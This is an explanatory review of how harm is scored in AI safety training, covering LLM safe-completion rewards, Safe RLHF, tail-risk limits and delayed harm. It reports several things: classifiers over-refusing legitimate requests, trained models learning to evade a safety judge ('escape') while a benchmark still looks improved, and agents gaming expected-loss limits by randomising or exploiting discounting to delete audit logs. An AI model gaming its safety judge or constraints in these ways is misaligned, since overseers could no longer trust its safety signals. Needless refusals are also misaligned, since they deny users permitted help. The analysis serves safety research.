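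A model that refuses more harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more legitimate ones. Filters outside the model can also block harmless requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that evaluators saw refusals on about 35% of the tasks in one benchmark and on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in another. The refusals came from added classifiers, which passed the requests to a different model. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 but accepts that its classifiers will still block some benign uses, because it wants a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

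### Safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues propose judging the response instead of the request. OpenAI used their method, safe-completion training, for GPT-5. It has two stages:

1. The model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives.
2. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response for safety s and another for helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s.

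Severity enters through s. A response that complies fully with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by offering a safe alternative. Some invented scores for the fireworks question show the effect:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
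| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A severe violation scores 0 however helpful the response is, so the worst cases are still treated as all-or-nothing, as in a forbidden set. Helpfulness can make up for a minor violation, and in the last row a minor violation raises the score. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but the product guarantees this only if the judge marks minor violations down steeply enough. It also gives all severe violations the same 0, however much they differ.

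The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also more helpful than the refusal model's, by over one point on a four-point scale.

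Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower, which the three-point difference in the share rated safe hardly reflects.

On 620 prompts about biological risks, a model judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in much more than safety training.

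Some researchers still defend refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

### Learning a cost from people's judgements

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, point out that a single ranking forces people to combine the conflicting aims of helpfulness and safety, since a refusal may be both the safest and the least helpful response. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements on helpfulness and harm and trains a model for each.

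The harm model assigns a cost C to each response. People supply two kinds of information for a pair of responses: which is more harmful, and whether each one is harmful at all. Training minimises

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ C(response 1)) − log σ(s₂ C(response 2))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term puts the costs in the right order. It depends only on differences, so adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged, and a limit on cost would have no natural position. The binary labels fix this by pushing harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. A Lagrange multiplier then keeps the average cost within a limit while the language model learns to be helpful.

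The resulting cost is graded, with zero separating responses labelled safe from those labelled harmful. The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe responses can offset a harmful one. For example, three responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.25, which satisfies a limit of zero.

Ji and colleagues extended the method to models that also accept images. They found that people focused on different parts of an image and therefore gave inconsistent safety labels, so they divided harmful responses into minor, moderate and severe. They also trained two versions of a filter on their data, one with graded labels and one with binary labels. The graded version detected harmful content with 85% accuracy and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless cases, compared with 78% and 47% for the binary version.

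### Probabilistic judges as rewards

A safety judge can also return the probability p that a response is harmful. Lee and colleagues studied the effects of training a language model with such a judge, mainly a commercial one called Jev. Using the same judge, they compared two forms of reward for responses to harmful requests. In some runs the reward was 1 − p, and in others it was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

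They were most concerned about confident misses, harmful responses that the judge considers safe with at least 93% confidence. A common way to save money is to send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge, which then never sees these responses. Training could have two bad effects on them. In concentration, harm becomes rarer overall, but confident misses make up a larger share of what remains. In escape, the confident misses themselves become more common. Invented figures for 1,000 responses show the difference:

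| | Harmful responses | Confident misses | Share of harmful responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |
| After concentration | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| After escape | 60 | 30 | 50% | 3% |

When training used Jev's probability as the reward, confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven, but they usually made up a larger share of the remaining harm. In the main run on Llama, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts.

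The binary reward led to escape. Confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, but Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 29% to about 16%, so the training would have appeared to work if the researchers had used only that benchmark. They did not try this reward on Qwen.

One possible cause is that the binary reward gave the model little to learn from. Training compares eight responses to the same prompt, and the model learns only from differences in their rewards. With the binary reward, all eight responses received the same reward for 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% when the reward was a probability. But using a probability does not guarantee safety either. When Lee and colleagues used the probability from an open judge, WildGuard, one of their two reference judges detected escape in one of two runs.

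No human checked the escape result. The researchers used other language models to identify harmful responses, and a human audit of two runs with the probability reward suggests that these models overestimate confident misses seven- to ninefold. The audit did not include the binary runs.

The experiment also suggests that binary labels do not always lead to more needless refusals. Llama refused fewer borderline prompts after training on the binary reward (9% and 24% in the two runs, down from 29%), whereas Qwen refused far more after training on the probability (48% and 77%, up from 18%). Every run also penalised refusals of harmless prompts, and the balance between that penalty and the harm reward may matter more than whether the harm score is binary.

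The judge's probability, like LoBiSaRL's hidden score, does not measure severity, so a response that is certainly an insult gets a lower reward than one that might be a recipe for poison.

### The case for a yes-or-no score

Binary labels are cheap. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to have Jev rescore 4,324 items, and about two dollars for its judgements over a whole training run. Graded labels don't have to be expensive either. The five-point human ratings for StrongREJECT came from a budget of $2,500, or about 37 cents each.

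People might also agree more easily on whether a response is harmful than on how harmful it is. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two people who each call 90% of responses safe at random would agree 82% of the time.

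| Source | Labels | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmful or not | 2 people | 0.21 |
| Lee and colleagues | Harmful or not | 2 models | 0.56–0.62 |
| Dataset used by Mu | Failed, partial or successful | 3 people | 0.823 |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Seven levels of severity | 3 models | 0.91 |

Agreement figures are higher for the graded labels, but this doesn't show that grading improves agreement. Lee and colleagues chose many of the responses for their human audit because automated judges disagreed about them. The alphas for graded labels also count a difference of one level as a small disagreement. Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, as when all three of Owiredu-Ashley's judges missed every escalating chain of actions. Redwood Research's labellers used binary injury labels throughout, but they disagreed far more often about adversarial passages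 than about ordinary ones. The difficulty of the cases seems to matter at least as much as the number of levels, and a fair comparison would need the same people to label the same responses both ways.

The strongest argument for pass or fail scoring is that its results are easier to compare. A reader can understand "16% of responses were harmful" without learning a scale, whereas a 60 out of 100 in *ANCHOR* has no equivalent among Owiredu-Ashley's seven levels. But two pass rates are comparable only if the judges use the same threshold, and Mu's six graders did not. If a test records grades, researchers can still report the share of responses above any cut-off, but they cannot recover grades from yes-or-no results.

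Most of these scales only put harms in order, so they can't be used for every comparison. Owiredu-Ashley's levels rank a permanent deletion of the user's files below a leak to an outsider, but they don't determine whether ten deletions are worse than one leak.

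## Graded costs and limits on the worst outcomes

Suppose a cleaning robot scuffs ten walls in one month and injures one person in the next. If each event lasts one step, an indicator cost gives the first month a total of 10 and the second a total of 1. A learner with a limit on its total cost would therefore choose the injury over the scuffs. A graded cost, such as 1 for a scuff and 1,000 for an injury, would correct this, but someone has to decide how much worse an injury is than a scuff.

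### Duration as a stand-in for severity

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) try to measure severity without asking anyone for such numbers. They compare two trajectories of an agent that should get as close as it can to the centre of a circle without entering a grey zone, where every step costs 1. The total costs are similar, but the longest unbroken stretch in the zone is 8 steps in one trajectory and 3 in the other. Eckel and colleagues consider the longer stretch more harmful. They also think it is less useful for learning, because the agent learns more about where the boundary lies from short visits.

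Their metric is the expected maximum of consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. Let d(τ) be the longest run of unsafe steps in trajectory τ, and l(τ) the trajectory's length. For each batch D of trajectories that the agent collects during training,

MCC(D) = the largest value of d(τ) / l(τ) in D

and EMCC is the average of MCC(D) over batches. If both trajectories in the example had 50 steps, they would score 0.16 and 0.06. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the highest batch scores.

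The metric changes some comparisons between algorithms. The cost rate in the table is the share of unsafe steps over all of training. WCSAC is a learner that limits its worst outcomes.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
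| Circle2D, level 3 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| PointCircle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PointCircle | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

CPO and WCSAC were unsafe equally often on Circle2D, but WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer. On PointCircle, SAC-Lagrangian took about twice as many unsafe steps as TRPO-Lagrangian, but they came in shorter stretches.

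The third row shows how EMCC can mislead. TRPO-Lagrangian learned to walk straight through the forbidden zone, with a cost of 9 per run against a limit of 5. Its EMCC score is low because nine steps out of 50 is only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost.

Duration is a reasonable guide to severity for speeding or exposure to heat, but a poor one for collisions. EMCC still classes each time step as either safe or unsafe, so a fatal crash that lasts one step scores the same as crossing a painted line for one step.

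### How safety engineers grade severity

Engineers outside machine learning have long graded harm directly. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how probable it is. "Catastrophic" is the highest of four severity categories:

| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
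|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

One such outcome is enough to put a hazard in a category. Significant environmental damage is catastrophic if it is irreversible and critical if it is reversible. The engineer then estimates the probability and looks up the risk level:

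| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

No cell in the risk matrix marks a risk as forbidden. A designated authority has to accept each risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the users must also agree to Serious and High risks. An improbable catastrophe, generally one with a chance below one in a million, gets the same risk level as a frequent but negligible mishap. Christiano defines a catastrophe as something we would not accept even once, and the matrix has no equivalent category.

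The scale is still coarse. Its top category has no upper limit, so one death and a thousand deaths are both catastrophic. The standard also rates each hazard separately, so fifty Medium hazards don't add up to a Serious one. These categories can help people decide which risks need attention, but a learning agent that adds up costs needs numerical costs.

### Costs that grow with the harm

Some benchmarks for reinforcement learning do supply numbers. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which draws its tasks from logistics and other planning problems, charges for each unit by which a quantity leaves its permitted range. If x is the quantity, L and U are the ends of the range and φ is a penalty factor, the cost is

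φ (L − x) if x is below L, φ (x − U) if x is above U, and 0 otherwise.

With φ = 2, a warehouse that should hold at least 100 units has a cost of 40 if it holds 80 and 160 if it holds 20. Each category of violation, such as unmet orders or excess stock, has its own φ, and the environment adds up the resulting costs. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some designers of self-driving systems similarly make the penalty for a collision grow with the car's speed at impact or with the damage.

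However, a number that varies doesn't necessarily measure severity. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains robots that act on camera images and spoken-style instructions. A vision-language model rates each image from 0 to 1 on five questions, and the method calculates a weighted sum of the ratings, with a maximum of 19. Tayal and Nambi set the weights by hand: 5 for how close the nearest obstacle is, 4 for whether the robot is heading towards one, 5 for contact, 2 for how hidden the obstacle is and 3 for lack of room to manoeuvre.

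None of these questions is about what the obstacle is, so a sofa and a child can get the same score. (For household tasks, the method uses other questions, including one about fragile objects.) The method then rescales the total to predict a yes-or-no label for the whole run. Like LoBiSaRL's hidden score, the result reflects how likely the label is to be "unsafe".

### The average of the worst outcomes

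Even with a perfect measure of severity, researchers still have to decide what the limit should apply to. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times that limit.

Tail risk, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. If q(u) is the cost that a share u of runs does not exceed, then

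CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1

For the policy in the example, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, the average of the ten worst runs. CVaR equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks.

A simpler alternative is to limit the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes this as a natural hard constraint, but it turns the graded total back into a yes-or-no label. A 10% limit on the chance of exceeding 25 would accept the policy above whether its bad runs total 26 or 26,000.

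The difference can be large in practice. One of Tetteh and Fleming's trained robots stayed within a limit of 25 in 94 runs out of 100, yet its ten worst runs averaged 116, so the six that broke the limit must have averaged at least 177.

### Training under a tail limit

Most methods adapt the Lagrange multiplier from constrained reinforcement learning, replacing the expected cost with the tail:

1. The agent acts and stores its experience.
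2. A neural network called a cost critic learns to predict the distribution of future cost for each state and action, usually as a set of quantiles. To learn the 90% quantile, training penalises predictions that are too low nine times as heavily as predictions that are too high. The prediction then settles at a cost that only 10% of outcomes exceed.
3. The method averages the highest quantiles. With 16 quantiles and α = 0.25, it averages the top four.
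4. The policy trains on its expected reward minus λ times this average, and λ adjusts as before, but to the tail instead of the expected cost.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues tested this in a maze with two routes to a goal (*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard beforehand. The long route always has a cost of 4 and earns less reward. The cost limit is 5, and the tail is the worst 5% of runs.

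If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, so it satisfies a limit on the average. Its tail cost is 20, because the guard appears in all of the worst 5% of runs. An indicator cost of 1 for every costly square would not distinguish between the routes.

The table shows how many of ten training runs ended with the agent taking the long route.

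| Chance of a guard | Average cost of the short route | Limit on the average | Tail limit (WCSAC) | Tail limit with optimistic exploration (ORAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.7 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

When WCSAC failed, it took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route and so did not explore enough. Their method, ORAC, trains several critics. Where the critics' estimates differ, ORAC explores as if the reward were higher and the cost lower than the average estimate. This helps the agent find the safe route, but it doesn't make the exploration safe.

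Limiting the worst outcomes can also worsen performance on other measures. In a simulation of a building with random power cuts, a standard learner's worst 5% of runs had a cost of 861, above the limit of 720. ORAC reduced that cost to 703, but the penalty for drawing electricity from the grid rose from 606 to 1,299.

On some tasks, no tested method meets the limit. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and found tail costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. They then tried stricter methods on one of the tasks, including several designed to reduce tail costs. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, the robots stopped earning reward, but the worst tenth of runs still had costs above about 130, against a limit of 25.

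McCarthy and colleagues did satisfy a tail limit on a modified version of the same task, with nearly the same reward as a standard learner (32.8 compared with 35.1). Their limit was 10 for 400 steps, the same rate as 25 for 1,000, but it applied to the worst quarter of runs rather than the worst tenth.

The results were much better for simulated running robots. Tetteh and Fleming's own tail-based method kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run on three tasks out of four. A version of the method that used average cost did the same on both tasks where they tried it. Training a standard algorithm with a lower limit on average cost sometimes worked too. A designer may therefore not need a tail-based method to keep the tail within the limit, but someone has to measure the tail to check.

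All of these Safety-Gymnasium tasks use binary costs, so their "worst" runs are the ones with the most unsafe events, not necessarily the most serious ones. Limiting tail risk and grading costs by severity are separate design choices, and an agent meant to avoid rare disasters needs both.

### The server under a loss limit

On the server, the losses are already graded. Suppose the agent must pick one action, and a limit applies to that action's loss. (Discounting would shrink the loss from a later audit, but there is none here.)

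| Action | Space freed | Expected loss | Average loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 GB | 10 | 10 |
| Clear caches | 5 GB | 2 | 2 |
| Delete old logs | 60 GB | 6 | 60 |
| Move a production table | 30 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Stop the payment service for an hour | 50 GB | 40 | 40 |
| Slow down users | 40 GB | 8 | 8 |

With a limit of 3 on expected loss, the agent can clear caches or move the production table, and it moves the table because that frees more space. The original forbidden list ruled out moving the table.

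If the limit is 7, deleting the logs also qualifies, and the agent deletes them. A limit of 7 on the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes excludes the deletion, because those outcomes are all failed audits, and the agent goes back to moving the table. The size of the tail hardly matters in this case, because the deletion's cost averages 30 over the worst fifth of outcomes and 12 over the worst half, both above the limit.

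The probability of the audit matters more. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the worst tenth would average 0.01 × 60 / 0.1 = 6, and the agent would delete the logs. A tail limit can miss a harm that is much rarer than the tail it averages. The designer could use the worst hundredth instead, but a learner would then have fewer relevant examples. *BCPPO* (2026), which presents another tail-based method, notes that learning signals drawn from samples of the tail can become noisier in inverse proportion to the tail's size, which would make them ten times noisier for the worst hundredth than for the worst tenth.

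### Who sets the numbers

A graded cost works only if its numbers are well chosen, and researchers have often chosen them badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

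The paper also asks how much risk each function would accept. Let G be the total reward for an outcome and p the probability of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If arrival is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −100, then p is 0.5, and the car should drive even if nearly half its trips end in a crash. For a tolerance of one crash in 100,000 trips, the crash would have to be worth about −10 million. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine was designed for a racing game.)

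These mistakes are partly an argument for binary costs, since a limit on the number of collisions would have prevented them. With graded costs, the designer still has to guess how many scuffs are as bad as an injury.

However, an indicator cost also sets a ratio of one between the harms it covers, because it counts them all as equally bad. A designer who doesn't know whether an injury is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as a scuff can still choose a much better ratio than that. Designers can also use the two tests above to catch a bad number before training begins, since people who can't put a figure on a crash can often say whether they would accept a given risk of one. An institution can make the judgement openly, as the Department of Defense did with its severity categories.

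### Separate limits for separate harms

Many people would object to placing a death and a sum of money on the same scale. The US standard puts a death and a loss of $10 million in one category, but this doesn't imply that they are equally bad. An agent that minimises or limits a single total, however, has to treat some amount of money as equivalent to a death.

The usual reply is to give each kind of harm its own cost function and limit. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) does this for tail risk, so that with K kinds of harm the agent must satisfy

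CVaR(C₁) ≤ d₁, CVaR(C₂) ≤ d₂, …, CVaR(C_K) ≤ d_K

On the server, the company might set separate limits for missing data and disruption to users, so that it doesn't have to decide how many minutes of downtime are as bad as a missing log. It might allow an average loss of 5 from missing data and 10 from disruption, each measured over the worst tenth of outcomes. The agent could then slow down users and free 40 GB, but it couldn't delete the logs or stop the payment service.

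When limits are set separately, the agent may lack comparisons between them that it needs. If the disk is so full that every action breaks at least one limit, someone has to rank the limits. The agent may also reach every limit at once without breaking any, and the combined harm could be more than the company would have accepted.

### Buying a severe harm with small savings

A limit on total cost can let an agent cause a severe harm if it causes few enough minor ones. If a scuff costs 1, an injury costs 1,000 and the limit is 1,100, the robot may injure one person as long as it scuffs no more than 100 walls. Such trade-offs aren't always mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* argues that trading one real harm against another is desirable if the weights are correct, since a correctly weighted fuel cost would hardly affect how often a car crashes. But this relies heavily on getting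 the weights right.

Offsetting is a worse problem in Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, because very safe responses have negative costs that can cancel out the positive costs of harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training. The paper's method replaces every negative cost with zero. The earlier example, with three responses at −2 and one at 5, then averages 1.25 instead of −0.25, and the average can reach zero only if no response is harmful. With this change, only a few responses per batch remained unsafe.

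*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limiting the average cost, arguing that enforcing safety on every response would require a constraint on the worst possible response, which makes training brittle. The results with negative costs removed suggest that a method can get much closer to safety on every response without making training brittle, but they don't guarantee that every response is safe.

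The robot's costs are all positive, so removing negative costs doesn't stop it from offsetting one very costly event by avoiding many scuffs. A tail limit helps only partly, because it applies to the total cost of a run. The designer can also rule out any single event that costs more than 500, however few scuffs the robot leaves. This brings back a forbidden set, but its boundary follows from the severity scale.

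An agent can also exploit a limit on expected loss by choosing its actions at random. On the server, a limit of 3 rules out deleting the logs every time. But an agent that deletes them 40% of the time and moves the table otherwise has an expected loss of exactly 3, and it frees 42 GB on average instead of 30. Its average loss in the worst tenth of outcomes is 24.6, so a tail limit of 3 would rule out this strategy.

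### Errors in costs and errors in labels

Neither approach penalizes a harm that nobody has thought of. They differ when people know about a harm but misjudge its size. With a label, an engineer can rule out moving the production table without knowing whether the loss would be 1 or 50. A graded cost requires an estimate of that loss, and an agent looking for the lowest-cost way to free space will tend to find actions whose costs are underestimated.

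On the other hand, a moderate error in a cost often doesn't change what the agent should do. If moving the table actually caused a loss of 5, the agent would still be right to move it, because the limit is 7. A wrong label on the same action either forbids it completely or permits it without reservation.

A designer can also include the uncertainty in the cost. Suppose the engineer thinks that moving the table has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 1 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50. The expected loss is 5.9, which is within a limit of 7, but the average loss in the worst 10% of cases is 50, which exceeds it. Under the tail limit, the agent therefore clears the caches instead and frees 5 GB.

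## Harm that comes late or builds up slowly

The calculations for the server have so far ignored time, so an audit next year counted as much as an outage tonight. Delay can hide harm in three ways. The harm may already be certain but not yet visible, as when the agent deletes logs that an auditor is certain to request in the spring. It may build up in amounts too small to set off an alarm, as when the agent slows down users every night for a year. Or it may fall outside the period or the state that the model records, as when the agent's run ends before the audit. A forbidden set can handle the first two kinds of harm with the right calculation, but it can't handle harm that the model leaves out.

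### States with no way back

A shield finds doomed states by calculating a winning region from a model of the environment. Doctors have no such model of a patient, and they can't try out dangerous treatments to build one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for doomed states in hospital records instead. It defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment they receive. In a rescue state, some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery, but the wrong treatment can take the patient out of that state.

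The method sets up two learning problems on the same records. In one, the reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. If Q_D(s, a) is the best achievable value after treatment a in state s, then

−Q_D(s, a) = the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a

A state is a dead-end exactly when this probability is 1 for every treatment. In the other problem, the reward is +1 for recovery, and the value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. The second calculation would be redundant if the estimates were perfect, but it helps catch errors when data are limited.

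Neither problem discounts the future, because discounting would make a later death count for less, as it did with the distant car crash. Each step in the records covers four hours, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain death in three days would count the same as an 83% risk of death now.

Fatemi and colleagues also derive a rule for avoiding treatments, which caps the probability of choosing a treatment at the best remaining chance of survival after it. A treatment that leads to a dead-end 80% of the time may therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time. The rule blocks hopeless actions but is lenient about others. On the server, where deleting the logs has a 10% chance of ending in a failed audit, it would let the agent delete them up to 90% of the time.

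The records covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each step included 44 measurements and one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained their networks on three quarters of the patients and tested them on a fifth. A red flag meant that the median estimate across the 25 treatments implied at least a 25% chance of death. The matching threshold for recovery was 75%. The researchers chose these thresholds because they gave the fewest errors, but a 25% risk is far below the certainty that the definition of a dead-end requires.

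Of the patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The method classified only 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead-end as early as 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If those rates apply to the whole test group, that is about eight of the 282 patients who died and five of the 2,660 survivors, who can't have been in a dead-end because they recovered.

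Fatemi and colleagues also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, starting 24 hours before each patient's first flag. The two groups looked alike until then, which suggests that some of the deaths were still avoidable. The estimated chance of survival fell four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased the doses, and other available treatments were safer by the same estimates. The treatment may have made these patients worse. But doctors may also have raised the doses because they saw the patients getting worse, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using records alone. The researchers did not test the method at another hospital, and they warn against using a flag to make yes-or-no decisions about treatment.

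The method needs only death as a label, so a binary label is enough for harm that is certain but not yet visible. However, the method needs many records in which that harm eventually happened.

### Harm that adds up

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the server's loss in one night exceeds 10. Slowing down users causes a loss of 8 a night, so the agent can do it for 100 nights and cause a total loss of 800 without setting off the alarm. An indicator cost based on the alarm would still add up to zero. To catch this kind of harm, the designer has to record the small losses and limit their total.

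Such a limit applies to a whole run, but the agent has to act one step at a time. Wachi and colleagues connect the two with a variable for the remaining budget. Let c_t be the cost at step t, which is never negative, d the cost limit and γ the discount factor. A run that ends at step T must satisfy

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᵀc_T ≤ d

The remaining budget before step t is the unspent part of the limit, divided by γᵗ so that it is in the same units as a cost at step t:

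b_t = (d − c₀ − γc₁ − … − γᵗ⁻¹c_{t−1}) / γᵗ

At the start, b₀ = d. Subtracting the cost of the current step and dividing by γ once more gives the next budget:

b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t) / γ

So c_t ≤ b_t exactly when b_{t+1} is at least zero, which is exactly when the total up to and including step t is within the limit. If the agent passes this check at every step, the last check shows that the whole run is within the limit. The converse also holds. Costs are never negative, so the total never falls, and a run that ends within the limit must have been within it all along. (The lemma as printed leaves the current step out of the total, but the proof needs it.)

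The forbidden set then consists of all states with a negative budget. The agent still has to look ahead. Suppose the limit is 300 over 100 nights, without discounting, and the least harmful action on any night is to move a table, at a loss of 1. An agent that checks only the current night can slow down users for 37 nights, which leaves a budget of 4. It moves a table on each of the next four nights, and on night 42 every action breaks the limit. An agent that looks ahead keeps at least one unit for each remaining night. It slows down users on 28 nights and moves a table on the other 72, for a total loss of 296.

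Discounting weakens the limit over long periods, because dividing by γ makes the remaining budget grow. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100, an agent can cause a loss of 1 at every step forever, since (100 − 1) / 0.99 = 100. After 10,000 steps the undiscounted losses total 10,000, and the agent still has its full budget. A designer who wants to limit accumulated harm should therefore not discount it.

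### Harm outside the model

Discounting can also hide a single large loss. Suppose the audit comes 500 steps after the agent deletes the logs, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. The loss from a failed audit then counts as

60 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 60 × 0.0066 ≈ 0.4

With a 10% chance of that audit, the discounted expected loss is about 0.04. Without discounting it was 6, so a limit of 3 ruled out deleting the logs and the agent moved the production table. With discounting, the deletion is well within the limit, and the agent chooses it because it frees the most space. Limiting the average loss in the worst tenth of outcomes doesn't help, since that average is only 0.4. The expected loss would exceed 3 only if the loss from a failed audit were more than about 4,600 before discounting. Even a delay of 69 steps would have been enough to bring the original expected loss of 6 within the limit.

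Discounting a later loss makes sense if there is a real chance that it will never happen. If the company had a 1% chance of closing at each step, an audit 500 steps away would be very unlikely to take place. But designers often choose a discount factor to make learning easier, and that choice also determines how much late harm counts. Wachi and colleagues allow costs and rewards to have different discount factors, so a designer can discount the gigabytes and still count the audit in full, but the standard Lagrangian method is simplest when both factors are the same.

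Removing the discount doesn't help if the run ends after 400 steps, because the total then excludes the audit. The designer could instead penalize the agent by the expected loss of 6 at deletion, but only if someone already knows about the audit.

The state can also leave out information that determines whether an action is harmful. Suppose auditors have their own copy of the logs from only one of two otherwise identical servers. If the model doesn't record who has copies, both servers are in the same state s, and deleting logs gets the same label on both. Deletion is acceptable only on the server whose logs the auditors have, so either label is wrong for one of the servers. A graded penalty can do no better than an average over the two. Shields and remaining budgets don't help either, because they are also calculated from s. More data would show how often deletions in s cause harm, but not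 on which server.

### Finding the step that caused the harm

When harm comes to light after a run has ended, a reviewer may be able to label only the run as a whole. TraCeS, the method that Low and Kumar developed for such labels, gives each step a score. Let p_t be the estimated probability that the run is safe up to and including step t. The score for step t is

q_t = p_t / p_{t−1}

and the score for the first step is simply p₀. If the estimates after three steps are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.24, the scores are 0.96, 1 and 0.25, so the third step looks responsible. Multiplying the scores gives 0.24, the probability that the whole run is safe. A neural network can therefore learn a score for every step from labels on whole runs or parts of runs. It keeps a running summary of the past, because an action that is harmless on its own may be the one that breaks a limit.

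The method assumes that no score exceeds 1, so nothing the agent does later can make an unsafe run safe again. Low and Kumar consider the assumption reasonable for safety-critical tasks, and it matches benchmarks in which costs are never negative. The assumption would be wrong for harm that the agent can repair.

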